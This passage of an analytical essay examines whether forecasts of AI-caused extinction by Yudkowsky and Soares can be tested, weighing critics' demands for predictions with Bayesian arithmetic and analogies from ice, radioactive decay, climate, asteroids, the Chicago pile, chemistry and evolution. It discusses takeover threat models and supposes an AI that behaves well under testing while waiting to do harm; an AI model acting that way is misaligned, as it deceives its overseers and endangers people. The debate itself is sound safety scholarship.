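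Christiano thought it unlikely but possible that Yudkowsky agreed with him about everything up to the arrival of advanced AI. In that case, he objected only to Yudkowsky claiming credit for those years afterwards. In a later discussion hosted by MIRI, Christiano said he was skeptical of Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the future and felt Yudkowsky was overselling it. With his own approach, Christiano could answer a much broader set of questions, though only with probabilities.

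If this argument is right, Yudkowsky can't cite GPT-3 or AlphaGo as a reason to trust his theory, but that isn't evidence against his forecast of the endpoint. Christiano seems to have recognized this, since he granted that it might be right to agree to disagree, in which case he should not have claimed the epistemic high ground.

Yudkowsky applies much the same rule to other people. In a discussion with Ngo, he counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. He told Christiano that being unsurprised in retrospect was not enough. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky himself had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI could do before it became fully general. "Not especially that come to mind", he answered, because on his model he was not supposed to know such things without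 "a rare flash of predictability".

### Barnett's demand for new predictions

Barnett made a stronger demand three years later, in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. In that May 2024 post, MIRI (2024) explained that it had moved its main effort from technical research to policy and communications, aiming to get the world to stop developing advanced AI. As Barnett understood MIRI's theory, a single AI with long-term values of its own will improve very rapidly until it can do almost anything physics allows, and will then kill everyone.

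Barnett wrote that anyone whose model supports all of that with high confidence ought to be able to get "novel predictions" out of it about the world before the disaster, so that others can check the model. He said MIRI's researchers rarely offered any, which made their theories of doom appear unfalsifiable. He also knew of no major prediction by MIRI in 20 years that events had confirmed, and took this as a reason to doubt that MIRI had special insight into AI. He called it a "cop-out" to answer that endpoints are easier to predict, because this seemed to reverse the usual pattern in forecasting without a good reason.

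Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they look because errors accumulate. If a quantity changes each year by a random amount that does not depend on earlier years, the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the time. A forecast for 25 years ahead is then about five times as uncertain as one for next year. When other participants brought up exceptions, Barnett agreed that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, but he had not seen Yudkowsky give a reasonable defense of the idea for AI.

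Another participant put the demand more carefully, arguing that knowing something true about a later time usually allows some predictions about the time before it, though only ones specific to the theory and not arbitrary ones. People who forecast that Covid would infect millions within five months also had a forecast for two months, even if they could not say how hard it would be to make a vaccine. Forecasters of the climate or of an asteroid strike can likewise say something about the intervening years. The participant applied the same idea to scale, arguing that anyone who can predict that a nuclear war would kill billions has a good explanation of how one bomb would kill millions.

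This version is much fairer to Yudkowsky than Barnett's. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he cared too little about the money invested in Intel to develop any expertise about it, and his theory didn't require him to. When Ngo asked how governments would respond to AI, Yudkowsky asked why anyone would expect him to know. Investment and politics are like the vaccine in the Covid example. But a theory about how minds work ought to have consequences for the minds that come before superintelligence.

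Yudkowsky did offer some forecasts of this kind. In the conversation about GPT-3, he said it would be "quite weird" if AIs spent a long time able to converse like people, and ambitious enough to run their own corporations, but not very good at science. He also suspected that systems trained by present methods, without much general intelligence, would remain worse at research than even people of very low ability. Ngo called this a strong prediction. But the two had trouble turning it into a test, because Yudkowsky thinks so little of scientific publishing that he would not have counted an AI whose papers passed peer review as evidence against him. Ngo found that reasonable but said it made tests on which they disagreed harder to find.

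These forecasts concern how abilities develop, so they bear on whether takeoff will be sudden. They provide little evidence about whether training will produce an AI with dangerous goals. To test that, the theory-specific predictions would have to be about the goals and behavior of weaker systems, as the nuclear example suggests. Someone who can explain why a superintelligence would kill everyone should be able to say what the same cause does in an AI too weak to kill anyone, even if the answer is that it has no visible effect.

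One reply to the careful version was that Leonardo da Vinci, long before anyone had a working aircraft, guessed that people would fly because birds do, and he didn't need to know the stages in between. The person who gave this example called it close to a claim about the laws of physics and thought of superintelligence in a similar way, since humans show that intelligence is possible and it would be odd if they had reached its limit. Barnett did not dispute this. But Leonardo could not have worked out from birds how many of the first pilots would crash, and Barnett objected to a similar step, from "superintelligence is physically possible" to a chance of extinction above 80 percent if there is no global pause.

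### How much a prediction is worth

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the demand. It says how far an observation should move someone who is comparing two theories:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival theory is true. The ratios for independent observations multiply.

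Suppose a person starts by giving the theory of extinction a 10 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the theory and its rival assign the same probability to every possible observation along the path, every likelihood ratio is 1, and the person will still be at 10 percent after watching AI develop for 20 years. Reaching 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, requires multiplying the odds by 171. On these assumptions, that whole factor has to come from the arguments about training and instrumental convergence.

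Modest predictions can also add up to strong evidence for a theory if there are enough of them. Suppose an event had a 60 percent chance under the theory and a 40 percent chance under its rival. If the event happens, the ratio is 1.5 in the theory's favor. Ten independent observations with that ratio multiply the odds by about 58, which raises the theory's probability from 10 percent to about 86 percent.

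Getting ten in a row would take great luck, however. If the theory is true and its probabilities are accurate, only about six of every ten such events will happen, and each failure divides the odds that the theory is true by 1.5. The table shows the final confidence of a person who starts at 10 percent.

| Questions asked | Answers that favor the theory | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10, with both theories giving the same probabilities | none can favor either | 10% |
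| 10, at 60 percent against 40 | 4 | 5% |
| 10, at 60 percent against 40 | 6 | 20% |
| 10, at 60 percent against 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 50, at 60 percent against 40 | 30 | 86% |

So a true theory whose forecasts differ only this much from its rival's would need about 50 independent questions to reach 86 percent. Independent questions are also hard to find, because ten forecasts that all come true because companies bought more chips than expected are closer to one observation than to ten. The gradualists' standard is reasonable, but few people on either side have published enough forecasts to meet it.

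The arithmetic also applies when people grow more confident in a theory. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who commented on MIRI's strategy, pointed out that people at MIRI seem to have become surer of their theory over the years. If events caused this, those events must have been more likely under MIRI's theory than under the alternatives. Different events would then have made them less sure, so the theory was testable all along. Turner said that in his experience people sympathetic to MIRI deny this.

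Turner's point follows from the fact that a person's current confidence in a theory must equal the average of the confidence levels they might hold after checking the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. If one possible result would raise their confidence, another must lower it. For example, if someone gives a theory a 50 percent chance and thinks there is a 90 percent chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 52 percent, then not seeing that evidence must lower it to 32 percent, because 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 32 = 50.

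Another commenter objected that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything. Turner agreed, and said he had meant only confidence gained from empirical evidence. MIRI could therefore reply that its members became more pessimistic by thinking harder about alignment. But then their pessimism is only as reliable as that thinking, and outsiders have to check the arguments themselves rather than treat the last 20 years as confirmation.

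Someone else in the discussion did name observations. Over the years, this person had kept seeing invalid reasoning about alignment, and other people's hopes for solving it had come to look more clearly flawed. They therefore predicted that the field will continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. This is a proper path forecast that could fail, but it doesn't separate the two sides well. Barnett trusts developers to fix problems as they appear, so he could also expect the field to lack a clear theory, and the likelihood ratio between this pessimist's view and his might be close to 1.

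### When both sides extend the same line

Yudkowsky's defense was that he and Christiano would predict much the same things for the next few years, because both knew the research on good forecasting and would extend straight lines on graphs as long as there were lines to extend. On this account, their agreement about the near term doesn't count against either of them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom Barnett credits with detailed predictions about AI, made the same case against Barnett. He thought that when two theories make the same predictions, counting that against only one of them misuses the idea of testability. In his view, critics should instead say that MIRI's theory and the more hopeful ones "make the same predictions until it's basically too late". He wrote that this is unfortunate for us but does not make MIRI's theory less plausible.

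This is arithmetically correct. A likelihood ratio of 1 favors neither side, so people who start at 90 percent and 10 percent may both stay where they are. But this doesn't help Yudkowsky persuade anyone, and if the path can't separate his view from Barnett's, only arguments about their starting points can. Barnett starts low because new technologies have not ended the world so far, while Yudkowsky starts high because of what he believes about minds and goals.

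But Christiano doubted that there was a tie. If Yudkowsky thinks that strange jumps happen often and Christiano thinks that they are rare, the two should give different probabilities to such jumps, even if neither can say which ones will occur. Christiano suggested collecting five possible surprises, each of which Yudkowsky gave a 20 percent chance and he gave 5 percent. If none of the five happened, the odds would shift toward Christiano by a factor of about 2.4. If exactly one happened, they would shift toward Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. Forecasters don't need a detailed picture of the path to take part, because expecting to be surprised is itself a forecast that people can score.

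Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, thought, contrary to Christiano, that the burden of making predictions fell on Christiano rather than Yudkowsky. He argued that Christiano claimed to know that progress would be smooth, while Yudkowsky claimed to know where it would end up but much less about how it would get there. Christiano should therefore list many concrete predictions, and Yudkowsky would bet against the list as a whole, since someone who finds the future less predictable should expect a long list of specific forecasts to do worse than its maker thinks. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky repeatedly offered to do this and spent hours looking for bets.

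Turner replied that under this arrangement only Christiano would risk being shown wrong, while Yudkowsky would judge the results against an unstated baseline. The objection is fair unless Yudkowsky also writes down numbers, in which case Bensinger's plan and Christiano's are nearly the same. The theories, as the two men held them, did not agree on every prediction, since they eventually found that their numbers differed on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

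Yudkowsky also complained that the quantities gradualists can predict are not the ones that matter. Researchers measure language models partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity had improved fairly smoothly, but nobody could have used that trend to predict when a model would become useful without retraining. Yudkowsky compared this to asking when people will land on the Moon and getting a graph of brain size over the last million years. Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast revenue, jobs or any existing test, and that Yudkowsky could propose other measures if those were the wrong ones. Christiano was skeptical if Yudkowsky could not propose any.

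Both are partly right, and the complaint applies to gradualists more than they usually admit. A successful forecast about the path earns trust only for the parts of a theory that made the success more likely. If Christiano correctly forecast the revenue of every AI company for ten years, that would be a good reason to trust him about the economics of takeoff. It would be a much weaker reason to trust anyone's view about whether a superintelligence will share human values, because people who agree about revenue, such as Barnett and Christiano, disagree about that.

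### What a deep theory should predict

A theory might also earn trust on subjects other than the future of AI. People trust astronomers' predictions of eclipses centuries away because the same physics has worked so often elsewhere. Yudkowsky's forecast relies on an idea he calls consequentialism, that capable minds choose actions for their expected results. He connects it with expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs each outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. In their conversation about AI's gains in ability, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions people had made with this theory.

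Yudkowsky said that this does not happen much, because simpler observations already cover what the theory predicts. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities connected with reproduction. That prediction impresses nobody because everyone already knew it, but evolutionary psychology would have been refuted if animals enjoyed rolling down hills instead. According to expected utility theory, people want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and combine these preferences and probabilities when they act. If a regulation stops someone making money one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another.

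Ngo granted that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory. But people have often become attached to an elegant theory and greatly overestimated how well the known facts supported it, and he thought making predictions in advance was almost the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in places where nobody had thought of applying it. Probability theory meets this standard because the central limit theorem, which describes how the sum of many small independent effects behaves, has so many uses. Ngo found it strange that a theory could support such strong claims about things nobody can yet verify without helping people understand things they can verify now.

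Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that people have already seen what both do. In his view, a thinker can either reason carefully from those two or claim to know nothing while relying on an unstated theory. He compared himself to a person lost in a forest who works out which way is probably north without waiting for a tested theory of forests. He added that such a person should walk with less confidence than someone who has a map.

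The forest comparison is sensible, but Yudkowsky concedes a good deal by making it. He said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would tell people that their perpetual motion machine could not work. Since it is not, he says that things look a certain way and that people should watch for a "miracle", meaning an unexpected development that helps. When Ngo asked how likely such a miracle was to save humanity, Yudkowsky disliked giving a number but put it at less than 10 percent, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. That estimate leaves little room for error, given that he says he is finding his way without a map.

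Expected utility theory may be able to do better than Yudkowsky claimed. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used it to work out a prediction about bacteria in a comment on the conversation. A bacterium makes and uses many substances, often by several routes, and can turn some of them into one another. If it does not waste resources, one should be able to assign each substance a value at any given time so that the bacterium suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Wentworth had not seen data on whether this holds. If biologists found an exception and could not explain it as an overlooked benefit to the cell, he would consider it strong evidence against the theory.

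This is what Ngo had asked for. A success would show that selection tends to produce things that use their resources efficiently. That would support the idea that a heavily trained AI will also pursue its goals efficiently, though the support would be somewhat weaker because microbes and neural networks differ. It would not be evidence about what those goals will be, and success in one part of an argument for extinction does not establish the other parts.

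Yudkowsky's own history shows how a good abstract argument can mislead. In 2008 he argued against Hanson that AI could advance very quickly by improving its own design, or recursive self-improvement. But developers first made AI far more capable by training large networks with enormous computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument was not false about self-improvement, but that other things were also true and came first. He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond human ability, and he still expects it to take AI that far.

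Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect once the forecaster assumes that nothing else will make it less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in a similar way. Forecasts about the path are useful because they can expose this kind of mistake. The argument about self-improvement may have been sound, so nobody could have found the mistake by rereading it. Watching what made AI better each year showed that most of the progress came from something other than self-improvement.

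### Dangers without early signs

The remaining reply is that some dangers give no useful warning. In the discussion of MIRI's strategy, a commenter less pessimistic than Yudkowsky wrote that a correct theory may be unable to predict when advanced AI arrives, and that the first recognizable signs of disaster may come after the last chance to prevent it. The commenter expected a fairly safe AI that could do many office jobs to appear before a deadly one, but doubted that getting this right would make anyone take their fears more seriously. The doubt was probably justified, since people who expect no disaster also expect AI to do office work.

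Barnett's demand is too strong if he means that every true theory of disaster must make new predictions before the disaster happens. An AI that shares human values may look the same to testers as one that behaves well while it waits for a chance to do harm, so good behavior would be only weak evidence for either. A theory that describes this situation is no less likely to be true because it is hard to test.

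Years without a disaster can still count against some versions of the theory. Kokotajlo noted that anyone who says an event will happen at some unknown time gives it a small chance of happening tomorrow, so each day without it is slight evidence against them. If a theory implies a 5 percent chance of disaster every year and its rival implies none, ten years without a disaster lower the theory's probability from 10 percent to about 6 percent. This mostly doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because their forecast is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. Years without superintelligence are evidence against people who expected it early, but almost no evidence about what it would do.

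People who expect no early warning can escape this objection, but the years so far have given no evidence for their theory either. The absence of early signs explains why a true theory might have no record of successful predictions, but it can't replace that record. To hold that extinction is nearly certain, they must rely almost entirely on the arguments about training and power-seeking, and Thorstad's objection that an AI could have flawed goals without having murderous ones applies fully to those arguments.

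## Analogies from physics and chemistry

Barnett complained that Yudkowsky's claim reverses the usual pattern, in which forecasts get worse further into the future. Bostrom (2009) gives an exception to this pattern in *The Future of Humanity*: we may have no idea where a traveler will be an hour into her journey, but can predict that she will have arrived after five hours. Physics and chemistry have many more exceptions, and both sides of the dispute have used them. Each outcome is predictable for its own reason, and the example supports a forecast about AI only if that reason also applies to AI.

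### Ice in hot water

The ice cube in Yudkowsky and Soares's book melts however its molecules happen to move, so a physicist can predict the melting without tracking the nearly 10^24 molecules in a 20-gram cube. Random collisions keep rearranging the energy in the glass, and it can spread among the molecules in far more ways once the ice has melted. If the glass holds 200 grams of water at 80°C, the melted arrangements outnumber the frozen ones by a factor with more than 10^23 digits.

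The same physics gives the final temperature, about 65°C if no heat escapes, and shows when the ice will not melt completely. For example, twenty grams of water at 20°C can melt only a quarter of the cube. The outcome therefore depends on a few easily measured starting conditions, such as masses and temperatures, and physicists can ignore everything else about the molecules.

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. For ice, "unlikely" has a clear meaning, because physicists count the possible arrangements, give each the same weight and get answers that experiments confirm. Nobody has a comparable way to count goals. Even if most conceivable goals would be fatal to people, training might favor the harmless ones heavily enough to make up for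 their rarity.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most possible motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are poisoned. The comparison is a little unfair, since people have long experience of coworkers and none of superintelligence. But inexperience only leaves the probabilities of different goals unknown, whereas a forecast as confident as the one about ice would require fatal goals to have nearly all the probability.

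Quirk admires the passage about the ice cube but objects that comparing a forecast with physics implies as much confidence as people have in a law of nature. Quirk guesses that even Yudkowsky and Soares are not quite that sure.

### A radioactive atom

In the 2024 discussion of MIRI's strategy, a commenter answered Barnett with what they called a "very dumb example". If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but anyone can be very certain that it will have decayed after an hour. The chance that it survives until time t is

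P(survives) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the half-life. An hour is 60 half-lives, so the atom has a chance of 2^(−60) of surviving that long, or about one in a billion billion.

| Time | Chance that the atom has decayed |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1% |
| 30 seconds | 29% |
| 1 minute | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | all but 2^(−60) |

The state of the atom is easy to forecast at one second and at one hour, and hardest at one minute, when there is a 50% chance that it has decayed. This is an exception to Barnett's pattern. But the example also supports his demand for predictions, because the formula gives exact odds for every moment. With a million such atoms, a physicist would expect about 500,000 to be left after a minute, give or take 500. If 600,000 were left, the physicist would already know that something was wrong with the forecast for the hour.

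The figure of 2^(−60) also assumes that the half-life is one minute. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone mislabeled the sample and the atom is stable, its chance of surviving the hour is about 5 percent, and the 2^(−60) adds almost nothing. A forecast of the endpoint can be no more reliable than the forecaster's grounds for thinking that the law behind it applies. For the atom, a few minutes of counting decays in the sample would remove most of the doubt. In the dispute about AI, the doubt is mostly about whether the assumed law applies, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable test.

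Radioactive decay is a better model of an earlier step in the argument, that someone will eventually build superintelligence. If the chance were a constant 5 percent each year, the chance over 40 years would be 87 percent, even though nobody could predict the year. A treaty could lower the yearly chance, whereas ordinary human activity doesn't affect an atom's half-life.

### Climate and weather

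Another defense of Yudkowsky was that scientists can make reasonable forecasts of the climate in 2100 even though they cannot forecast the weather two months ahead. Critics replied that this compares two different quantities. Climate is an average of weather over many years, and averages are easier to forecast than the state of the atmosphere at a particular time. A climate scientist with a forecast for 2100 almost always has forecasts for 2040 and 2070 too, and people would be right to distrust one who did not. For the analogy to work, the climate in 2040 would have to be harder to forecast than the climate in 2100.

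Warming over the next few decades is generally easier to forecast than warming by 2100, largely because nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, compared five emissions scenarios. Its best estimates of warming since the late 19th century ranged from 1.5°C to 1.6°C for 2021 to 2040, and from 1.4°C to 4.4°C for the last two decades of the century. Each figure assumes an emissions path, so anyone who wants a single forecast for 2100 has to forecast emissions first. One critic added that a real forecast would also have to allow for nuclear fusion, deliberate cooling of the planet and advanced AI itself.

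The defender then offered the Gulf Stream as a case where the later date is easier to forecast. The defender estimated that it will almost certainly have collapsed by 2100 but has about a 60 percent chance of still flowing in 2040. These figures are loosely based on a projection that the wider Atlantic circulation will collapse by 2095, with 2050 as the median date. Many climate scientists dispute that projection. The example is still logically sound because, as with the atom, the event happens once, at an unknown time, and does not soon reverse. The forecaster again has odds for the years in between.

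Climate science better supports another of Yudkowsky's points, that extending a trend may not be enough. AI systems now forecast the weather well by learning from past weather. RealClimate (2024), a site where climate scientists write about their field, explains why the same method cannot produce climate forecasts. Weather forecasters have 45 years of skillful predictions to learn from, and new weather mostly falls within the range of past weather, but the climate of 2050 or 2100 falls outside the range of past climate. A system that does not account for what drives the climate cannot predict what happens when those drivers change.

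A gradualist who extends graphs of revenue and test scores to superintelligence could make the same mistake. Climate scientists avoid it by modeling causes. RealClimate notes that they have a much shorter record of successful forecasts than weather forecasters do, but they can estimate climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and check the estimate against past changes in climate. Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable measurement of how an AI's goals change as it becomes more capable.

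### An asteroid on its way

Critics of MIRI used asteroids to illustrate what they expect from a theory of doom. An astronomer who predicts an impact can also predict where the asteroid will appear in the sky beforehand, though perhaps not its color. One critic thought people would want to check those positions before moving everyone into underground bunkers. The request is reasonable because astronomers need no extra theory to predict the positions. They fit an orbit to past observations and use the law of gravity to calculate where the asteroid will go, including whether it will hit Earth.

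New observations also change the forecast of the impact. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and on February 18, 2025, NASA put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at 3.1 percent. Within a week, further measurements of its path had reduced the estimate to almost zero.

But astronomers can learn from an orbit only whether the asteroid will hit. Two astronomers could agree about its every position and still disagree about whether anyone would survive, and no further observation of the orbit would settle the disagreement. A defender of MIRI made a similar point with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. People who expect the dog to die and those who expect it to live can both predict that the fire will spread. The critics' demand is therefore harder to meet than the asteroid analogy suggests, because many of them agree with MIRI that AI will become very powerful.

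Physicists can forecast the damage from an asteroid because they know how much energy a rock of a given mass and speed carries, and they can study craters and test smaller projectiles. In an exchange about whether anyone can put a probability on extinction from AI, one participant argued that intelligent beings who had never seen a large impact could still work out its effects from physics and geology. The other agreed but thought AI was different, because people who argue about AI don't share a basic account of what would happen, as people who study impacts do even when they disagree about the numbers.

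The first participant had also argued that the world already contains more than enough evidence about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. That may be right, and if so, a forecast of extinction doesn't have to wait for a precedent. But people who have studied much of this evidence still disagree about how training shapes an AI's goals, so for now none of them can claim to be as certain as an astronomer.

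### The nuclear pile

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction to argue that takeoff could be sudden, not that its outcome is predictable. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and Yudkowsky replies that a small change in a feedback process can make a huge difference to its results.

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous one. After n generations, the number of neutrons has grown or shrunk by a factor of k^n. If k is 0.999, about 0.005 percent of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start, so raising k by 0.2 percent increases the result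 by a factor of nearly 500 million.

Yudkowsky also asked whether an almost critical pile, one with k just below 1, existed before the first critical one at the University of Chicago. He answered, "Yes, one hour earlier". This is a good reply to a later argument by Barnett and colleagues against any sharp line between AI that people can control and AI that can kill them. They place Microsoft partway along a continuum of power, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily take over the world either. They expect AI to pass through the same middle region, giving people time to correct mistakes. But k also varies continuously, and the pile passed through the values just below 1 very quickly, so the existence of intermediate stages doesn't show how long they will last.

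Physicists foresaw the chain reaction before they produced one, though. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* describes how Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi considered it a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 percent. Szilard was right, and he had reasoned from theory, without a precedent. Over the next few years Fermi and his colleagues replaced their guesses with measurements.

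They could measure how close they were because a pile below criticality still multiplies neutrons. With a steady neutron source, the number of neutrons in the pile settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.9 this is 10 times the level from the source alone, at 0.99 it is 100 times, and at 0.999 it is 1,000 times. The reciprocal of the count falls toward zero as k approaches 1, so plotting it gives an estimate of where the pile will become critical.

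Before building the Chicago pile in November 1942, Fermi's team had measured a series of smaller piles that could not go critical. As they stacked the new pile's graphite and uranium, they counted neutrons at successive heights and forecast that it could go critical at about the 57th layer. They finished that layer on the night of December 1 and stopped. The next day Fermi had a colleague pull out the last control rod in stages, and used a slide rule to predict where the neutron count would level off after each stage. That afternoon, as he had forecast, the count kept rising. It was doubling about every two minutes when Fermi shut the pile down.

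So the theory that predicted the jump also predicted the approach to it. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that only people with neutron counters could see the approach. The pile produced about half a watt that day, too little for an economist tracking its useful output to notice. Forecasters can apply this lesson to AI only if they know which quantity to measure.

Christiano suggested measuring how fast AI research progresses. He expected AI's contribution to grow until people and AI together advanced the field twice as fast as before. The pace might double again in six months, and then in three. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when it was improving about as fast as they could improve it. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure real progress in AI, and asked what the graph's vertical axis would be. If he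 is right, nobody can plot an approach to the threshold. But then nobody can tell how near the threshold is, or whether AI has one, and the nuclear pile shows only that a sudden jump is possible.

The multiplication factor alone also doesn't determine how fast a reaction grows. In a uranium pile, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons emerge late, some by many seconds, which stretches the average generation to around a tenth of a second. At k = 1.001, 10,000 generations then take about 17 minutes. If each generation took a month, as a round of AI improvement might, the same 10,000 generations would take more than 800 years. Yudkowsky said that, under anything like present arrangements, it makes little difference whether AI is mediocre at self-improvement for an hour or a month before it becomes great at it. But for the people standing around the Chicago pile, it mattered a great deal that the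 reaction took two minutes to double instead of a fraction of a second.

Their margin was narrow, however. If k exceeds 1 by more than the share of late neutrons, the reaction no longer depends on them and can multiply many times in a second. According to Quirk, the book names speed, narrow margins and self-amplification among the "curses" of engineering problems like this one, and adds that with AI nobody knows how wide the margin is. This is a strong argument for caution, but a reactor is not an example of a predictable endpoint, because once critical it may run steadily for months or destroy itself, depending partly on what its operators do.

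### Chemical equilibrium

Another participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that chemists can easily predict the stable products of many reactions, while the short-lived substances that form along the way are hard even to observe. Here the path really is more obscure than the endpoint. For a reaction at constant temperature and pressure, chemists calculate the balance of products and starting materials from the equilibrium constant:

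K = e^(−ΔG°/RT)

ΔG° is the difference in free energy between the products and the starting materials under standard conditions, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. The lower the free energy of the products, the more of them there will be at equilibrium. At room temperature, each drop of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in ΔG° multiplies K by ten. Chemists can use the formula without knowing the route the reaction takes.

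Barnett accepted this example. He wrote that theory and experiment give strong reasons to expect chemicals to settle into equilibrium, but that he had seen no compelling argument that the world will settle into a specific, easily predicted state after advanced AI, more or less regardless of how people develop it. Even if it did, he would want further evidence that everyone would be dead in that state. Yudkowsky and Soares would point to instrumental convergence, since an AI with almost any goal would have a use for the resources that people need. This is a reason to expect change in a certain direction, but unlike a chemist, they cannot calculate where the change stops.

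Even in chemistry, knowing the most stable state is not enough to predict what will happen. At room temperature and pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond by about 2.9 kilojoules per mole, yet diamonds have lasted for billions of years. To become graphite, the carbon atoms would first have to break strong bonds, and they almost never have enough energy to do so. Thermodynamics identifies the stable state, but estimating how long a system will take to reach it requires kinetics.

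Conditions during a reaction can determine which products appear. When hydrogen bromide reacts with butadiene, a simple hydrocarbon, it yields mostly the faster-forming product at −80°C and mostly the more stable one at 40°C. In the cold, molecules of the faster-forming product lack the energy to convert into the more stable one.

No party to the dispute seems to have raised the distinction between thermodynamics and kinetics, although it exposes the main weakness of the chemical analogy. An argument that a misaligned superintelligence would benefit from removing people is like a calculation that graphite is more stable than diamond. Neither shows what prevents the change or for how long. Laws, rival AIs or the AI's own aversion to killing might prevent it from removing people briefly or permanently.

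The discontinuity side can reply that a superintelligence, unlike carbon atoms, might search for a way around a barrier. Quirk describes intelligence as the ability to find routes through reality to wherever one wants to go, and on that view few barriers that people could build would last. This is a reasonable argument about what a superintelligence could do, but an AI without that goal will not look for a route to a world without people, and chemistry doesn't help predict whether an AI will want people gone.

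### When endpoints are easier to forecast

People can forecast an endpoint better than a path when a well-tested law connects the start to the end, the end state is stable, and most starting details have little effect on the outcome. The system also needs enough time to reach the end state. Melting ice and the decay of an atom with a known half-life meet all these conditions. The Chicago pile followed a well-tested law but had no single end state.

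The claims that superintelligence is possible and that someone will build it come fairly close to predictions in physics and chemistry of where a system ends up, made without tracing its path. Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. Choices about research funding may change when a capability arrives, but a neglected capability becomes easier to reach as general knowledge grows. One defender of Yudkowsky similarly noted that physics made it easier to predict that people would someday send a probe to the Moon than to predict when. But Bostrom does not extend the conjecture to the results of having these capabilities, which he writes may depend on the order in which technologies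 arrive, on laws and culture, on people's choices and on chance.

The law missing from the argument that a superintelligence would be misaligned is a theory of which goals an AI acquires from its training. Researchers could test such a theory by predicting, before they train a range of systems, which unintended goals each will have and how those goals will change as the systems get larger. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor their critics have a theory that has passed such a test.

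Extinction is easily shown to be stable, but a world in which a friendly superintelligence prevents anyone from building a hostile one might be just as stable. Similarly, anyone can predict that a tossed coin will end up lying flat, but that doesn't help predict which side will be up. Bostrom also points out that a closed system with a finite number of states may repeat a cycle forever instead of settling into one of them.

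The discontinuity side would therefore need to show that worlds where people survive do not last. A constant 5 percent risk of extinction each year would give a more than 99 percent chance of extinction within a century. If the risk started at 5 percent and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 10 percent. So besides showing that control over a superintelligence could fail, the discontinuity side must show that the yearly risk of failure stays high, or is very high at the outset, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

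Researchers can partly test whether the starting details matter by having separate teams train AIs with different data, methods and designs, then checking whether the same dangerous goals appear in all of them. If the same goals did appear, it would matter less which company built superintelligence or how. If careful teams reliably got safer systems than careless ones, forecasting the outcome would require forecasting how careful the developers will be.

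## Analogies from evolution

No tested law predicts which goals an AI will acquire from its training. Yudkowsky and Soares look for evidence in natural selection, the only process known to have produced minds as capable as ours. People who expect discontinuous AI progress draw two lessons from it. The first is that AI might advance abruptly, since humans came to dominate the planet in a short time by evolutionary standards. The second is that an AI might acquire goals other than those its training favored, since natural selection favored reproduction, yet people eat ice cream and use contraception. A reader can accept either lesson without the other, and the first bears only on how sudden takeoff will be.

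### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, which is less than 0.2 percent of the history of life. In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the impact on the world. Natural selection favored chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other humans, but the resulting brains could also master physics and metallurgy and build nuclear power stations. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that because natural selection can have added only so many genes since the split, a small change to the design of a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to produce a mind of far wider reach. If he is right, abrupt gains in ability are possible, much as a small change to a nuclear pile near criticality can abruptly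 raise its output.

Christiano had already tried to answer this example. He wrote that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution did not select them for usefulness. Selection steadily changes whatever it selects for, but other traits can change very quickly as a side effect. Companies will select AIs for usefulness, so Christiano expected it to rise smoothly. He thought this explained the human leap much more simply than supposing that intelligence behaves unlike other technologies.

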